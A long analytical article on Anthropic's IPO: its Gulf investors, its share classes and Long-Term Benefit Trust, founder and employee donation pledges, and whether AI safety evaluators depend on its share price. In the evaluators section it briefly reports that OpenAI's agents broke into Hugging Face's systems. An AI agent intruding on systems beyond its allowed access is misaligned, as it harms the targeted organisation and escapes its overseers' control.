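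Anthropic was not the seller, but it had some say in who bought the stake. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, and that the Amodeis could object to a buyer although they were not running the sale. Anthropic has not publicly explained why Saudi money was a security risk and Abu Dhabi's was acceptable. The two governments differ in their foreign relations and technology partnerships, which may have affected the decision, but they are hard to distinguish on political freedom. If CNBC is right that the founders could object, Anthropic at least partly chose to accept Mubadala.

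At that point Anthropic could still say that the money had gone to FTX's creditors, not to itself. By July 2025 it was considering direct investment from the Gulf, and Wired published parts of Amodei's message to employees explaining this. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading AI companies without access to that money.

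Amodei distinguished between selling shares to these governments and building large data centres on their territory. A government could seize or restrict machines on its territory, whereas a purely financial stake would give it only money. But he acknowledged that an investor who might join the next round has influence even without a vote, because the company wants to keep it happy. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without making other concessions, and refusing any that the investors requested.

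Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala helped found, co-led the February 2026 round. No public evidence shows that either got anything beyond shares. The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looks weaker in hindsight, since the company has now raised far more than $100 billion, most of it from other investors. Amodei could not have counted on that in 2025. Even so, his message had changed the standard for investors from sharing Anthropic's mission to being unable to interfere with it.

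### What protects the mission now

Anthropic's prospectus describes a company that no longer relies on friendly shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this balancing duty could lead some investors to value the stock lower.

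The duty allows directors to be cautious but does little to make them cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic has released a dangerous model has no such right. Courts also accept any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

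What matters more is who chooses the directors, and Anthropic has divided its shares into five classes to settle that.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
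| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect four of the company's seven directors, although one of those seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. Four of the five trustee positions are filled by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI,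 2026), so their power is mainly to choose directors and give advice.

The founders' single Class F share decides the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the founders' shares make up about a tenth of the company, but the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the vote even if they sold or gave away nearly all of their stock. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any vote.

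There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. Public shareholders would therefore decide when the founders disagreed, perhaps over safety. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then be the most powerful single party in the company.

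The investors who had replaced FTX lost power in the listing. Until then, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The founders' share now carries the deciding vote on every seat that the trust does not fill. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, each about as much as Alameda originally bought, and both hold Class N shares. Their terms are roughly those that Amodei says he gave Bankman-Fried. A Class N share generally converts to Class A if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer's vote would count only within the 49.9%.

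### Who can overrule the trust

Critics doubt that the trust could stop the founders in a serious dispute. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he expects the founders largely to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the trust resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which fairly describes the four trustees' careers. Before the prospectus appeared, loops found no clause in the company's charter letting shareholders override the trust, and guessed that this power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

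OpenAI's experience shows why employees matter here. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but that was not enough to keep him out. OpenAI's employees prevailed without any formal power over the board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would have some formal power from the start.

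Only three for-profit companies, including Anthropic, have ever given a guardian of their mission the power to override investors, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. The other two, evidently OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, are discouraging precedents. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism.

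There is a good argument for letting someone overrule the trustees. They appoint one another and shareholders cannot vote them out, so without an override a foolish or captured trust could control the board forever. Anthropic's employees also understand its models better than a former central banker does, and many joined because they were worried about AI. But founders and employees own a great deal of stock. If the trust's directors halted a profitable model because it was dangerous, the people who could overrule them would be among those with the most money to lose. The trustees have no financial stake so that they can make such decisions, and the override weakens their power most in those cases.

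The structure does not require any of these people to be cautious. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic has also turned some safeguards it once promised to adopt on its own into recommendations for the whole industry, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on the change.

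Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, defended this to Time magazine, saying that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company believes that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. The research organisation GovAI largely agrees. It says that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. But it also warns that many companies modelled their own safety policies on Anthropic's.

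Kaplan may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but Amodei gave employees much the same reason for taking Gulf money, which was that Anthropic needed it to stay at the front. This reasoning gets stronger as competitors improve, and neither man has said when it would stop applying. The share classes leave that decision to the founders and directors, who are free to decide that it still applies, and prevent Amazon, Abu Dhabi and the public from making the decision for Anthropic.

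## Effective altruist shareholders and donors after FTX

The FTX estate sold its last Anthropic shares in June 2024, but other money linked to effective altruism stayed in the company. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had invested before FTX did, and several founders and early employees were close to the movement. Money at first went from the movement into Anthropic, but this has partly reversed because the shares are now worth so much that their owners plan to give away many times what the first investors put in.

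### The early shareholders

The size of Tallinn's stake is not public. A share bought at Alameda's price in October 2021 was worth 86 times as much at the first day's close. Tallinn presumably paid less than Alameda because he invested a round earlier, in the Series A. If he kept his shares, each $1 million he invested then would have become at least $86 million.

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) cites a New York Times report in which a spokesperson said the couple made the transfer in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit.

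Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), says the nonprofit is Good Ventures Foundation, through which the couple make many of their grants. In September 2026 he put its Anthropic stock at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025. The increase is plausible. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, which would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion, or about $6.3 billion after allowing for dilution from the new shares Anthropic sold in its three funding rounds over that period. The share price then rose by about half between the May round and 23 November, so the stake would now be worth roughly $9 billion to $12 billion if the nonprofit has sold nothing.

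The foundation's tax filing for the year to June 2024, in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, cannot confirm Bass's account because it predates the transfer. It lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, which makes the foundation a likely recipient of the shares. It also reports net assets of $7.76 billion, which is close to Bass's figure but is the value of everything the foundation owned, less its debts, before it could have received the Anthropic stock.

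### What founders and employees have promised

Much larger sums could come from people inside the company. The table shows the value of their promised donations, and of a fund that Anthropic controls, at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The share counts and estimates come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, some originally from TechCrunch.

| Source of the shares | Value | Who chooses the recipients | How far the promise binds |
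|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | about $118 billion | Founders | Not legally; each founder can withdraw |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | Anthropic | The fund has the shares but no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | about $21 billion | Employees | Final once a charity or donor-advised fund has the shares |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about $49 billion | Employees | Depends on the employees' gifts |

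The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven founders' stock at about $99 billion, based on the last private price. Less than a month later, the pledged portion alone was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

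Founders often keep their stock to keep control of the company, but Anthropic's founders can give theirs away without losing their Class F vote. They have to wait, though, because they promised not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

The employees' scheme is further along. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock therefore directs $4 million to charity. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-to-one rate.

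Anthropic pays the match to charities in non-voting Class N shares. This dilutes other shareholders, so Amazon, Google and Mubadala are helping to pay for donations that Anthropic's employees choose. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for this giving.

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, working charities may not receive the money for years, because many of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up the money permanently and gets the tax deduction immediately, but can take as long as they like to recommend grants.

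The Public Benefit Fund is a company project, so it does not count as EA-linked money. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it is a wholly owned company, not a registered charity, and may give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It started with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. The next increase would thus be possible at about $124.50 a share.

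Nobody knows how much of this money will go to effective altruist causes. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to the movement, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), and charities working on AI safety, global health and animal welfare are preparing for more money. But the gifts and pledges so far have been quite conventional, and few effective altruists would choose any of them on a calculation of lives saved per dollar. Anthropic pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of the first $500,000 went to a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at least one founder would give to Trump Accounts, the government's savings scheme for children.

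### What Anthropic's leaders say about effective altruism

Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Her claim to lack expertise is harder to accept than her account of how she identifies, which nobody can check. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded both GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Anthropic had already hired him when she spoke, as Fortune (2025) reported in February.

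Anthropic's founders had connections to effective altruism before the company existed. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about how he had chosen his donation for the previous year. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan told an audience in April 2025 that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, had spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes "could do the most good". The phrase fairly describes effective altruism, although the movement did not yet have its name. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Amodei then worked. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei.

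Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. The first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, named in 2023, included Zach Robinson, who was then running the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity group that later repaid its FTX grants. They also included Kanika Bahl, head of the health charity Evidence Action, to which Tuna and Moskovitz have given $200 million, and Neil Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell.

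Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving, and the other three current trustees made their careers outside effective altruism. So Anthropic has moved away from the movement in its choice of overseers as well as in its public language. Its leaders also had reasons to play down their connections to the movement, first because Bankman-Fried had disgraced it and later because the White House was hostile to it. Daniela Amodei's answer would have fit the record better if she had said, "We were influenced by effective altruism and no longer think of ourselves as part of it."

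The remaining ties create ordinary conflicts of interest. Karnofsky has worked on safety policy at Anthropic, in which his wife owns billions of dollars of stock, although many Anthropic employees also have a large financial interest in the company. A less obvious conflict involves Shah, one of the trustees Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested". Shah's employer, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, has received grants from GiveWell, and Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected more money for such work. A rise in Anthropic's share price could therefore help Shah's employer without enriching Shah. No public evidence suggests that this has affected Shah's decisions.

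### Do evaluators depend on the share price?

Bass makes the much broader accusation that Anthropic's stock finances the organisations meant to check the company, and that they cannot afford to let it fail. His main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Bass says Dario Amodei has proposed METR as an outside evaluator. He also names the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. He argues that Tarbell spreads fear of AI while METR offers the remedy, and that the same Anthropic shares fund both.

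The argument depends on several claims being true. Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, though only Bass identifies it as Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation funds AI safety. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists 2024 grants including $5.16 million and $4.03 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and $4.93 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the foundation made those grants before the couple transferred the Anthropic shares, so it must have paid for them with other assets.

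Bass also says that the stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio and that many safety organisations would go under if Anthropic did. If the foundation received shares now worth $7.7 billion and its other assets held their 2024 value, the stock would be almost exactly half of the total, or somewhat more than half at November's prices. But the foundation gave away $377 million in the year to June 2024, and the $7.76 billion it already had could fund 20 years of grants at that rate even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. A collapse would hurt grantees mainly by ending plans for growth.

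The weakest link is to METR, which Bass describes as "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED. Tarbell says its donors have no control over the journalism it supports, and the editors of the newspapers and magazines that print the articles decide what to publish. These rules prevent a funder from dictating a finding, but they do less to stop an organisation from avoiding conclusions its funders would dislike, and outsiders can rarely tell when this happens.

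Even a grantee that wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would have little to gain. Suppose a critical METR report lowered the price by 1%. A foundation with $10 billion of the stock would lose $100 million, and if it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall by $5 million across all recipients. METR would lose only a tiny part of that. The funder has a stronger incentive, because it bears the whole loss and chooses which groups to support. Moskovitz and Tuna removed their own profit motive by giving up the shares personally, but a foundation that wants to do more good still benefits when its assets rise.

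It is also unclear what a biased funder would want. Flattering evaluations of Claude would presumably help Anthropic. Frightening articles about AI might draw attention to its products or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, as Bass believes, but they might also lead to rules that stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Bass treats both praise and alarm as evidence for his theory, so it is hard to say what METR or Tarbell could publish to count against it.

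Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a more careful version of the criticism. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports with a $36 million grant. Stan does not accuse Redwood of bias, but argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly rises and falls with those companies' valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

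In Redwood's case, the possible conflict is the reverse of the one Bass describes. The funder's founders had put a large stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit, and the grantee was investigating Anthropic's main competitor. Bias from this conflict would have made Redwood too hard on OpenAI, which chose Redwood anyway. The grant also has not kept Redwood's staff from criticising Anthropic. In May 2025 Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, publicly objected when Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before releasing a model that had to meet it. Under Bass's theory, such criticism should not happen, though this is a single case.

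Stan's concern will probably become more serious as employees start to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They learned this when FTX collapsed and charities that had counted on Bankman-Fried's grants lost them within days. But a charity with 50 donors is not well diversified if all 50 work at Anthropic and plan to give its stock. Donors could mostly fix this by selling the shares as soon as they are allowed and holding something else until they make their grants. Charities that want to evaluate Anthropic could also publish what percentage of their income comes from its shareholders and staff, so that readers could judge the conflict of interest without reconstructing it from tax filings.

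### Bankman-Fried in the politics of 2026

Politicians and commentators raised the FTX connection again in September 2026, while Anthropic was in open conflict with the Trump administration. Four days after Bass's post, Strom (2026) argued in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir, that Anthropic and its allies in AI safety were a "clan" with shared money and beliefs. Strom says he leaves the investigative research to others.

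The financial half of his title is fair, since most of Anthropic's early money came from Bankman-Fried's businesses. Bankman-Fried and some of Anthropic's founders also came from the same movement, and people in AI safety often know one another and move between the same organisations.

Strom wrongly treats these facts as evidence about Anthropic's conduct today. Bankman-Fried no longer has any stake in the company. Strom writes that any independence among the safety groups is "entirely made up", but he shows only that their members know each other and hold similar views. The same reasoning would discredit central bank economists who studied together.

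He also points out that Bankman-Fried lobbied for regulation of cryptocurrency, as Anthropic does for AI, and quotes a post accusing Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly". Bankman-Fried went to prison for taking customers' deposits, not for his views on regulation. It is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic wants rules that would mainly hurt its competitors, but there is better evidence on this than the comparison with FTX. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and announced the donation. A critic could compare the laws that group supports with Anthropic's commercial interests.

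Other critics attack the movement's ideas. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a line from Amodei's 2010 post for GiveWell, in which he judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". The quotation is genuine, and many people will find it cold. Amodei was deciding where to give his own money, and a donor choosing between a charity that mostly saves infants and one that mostly saves adults makes a similar comparison, at least implicitly.
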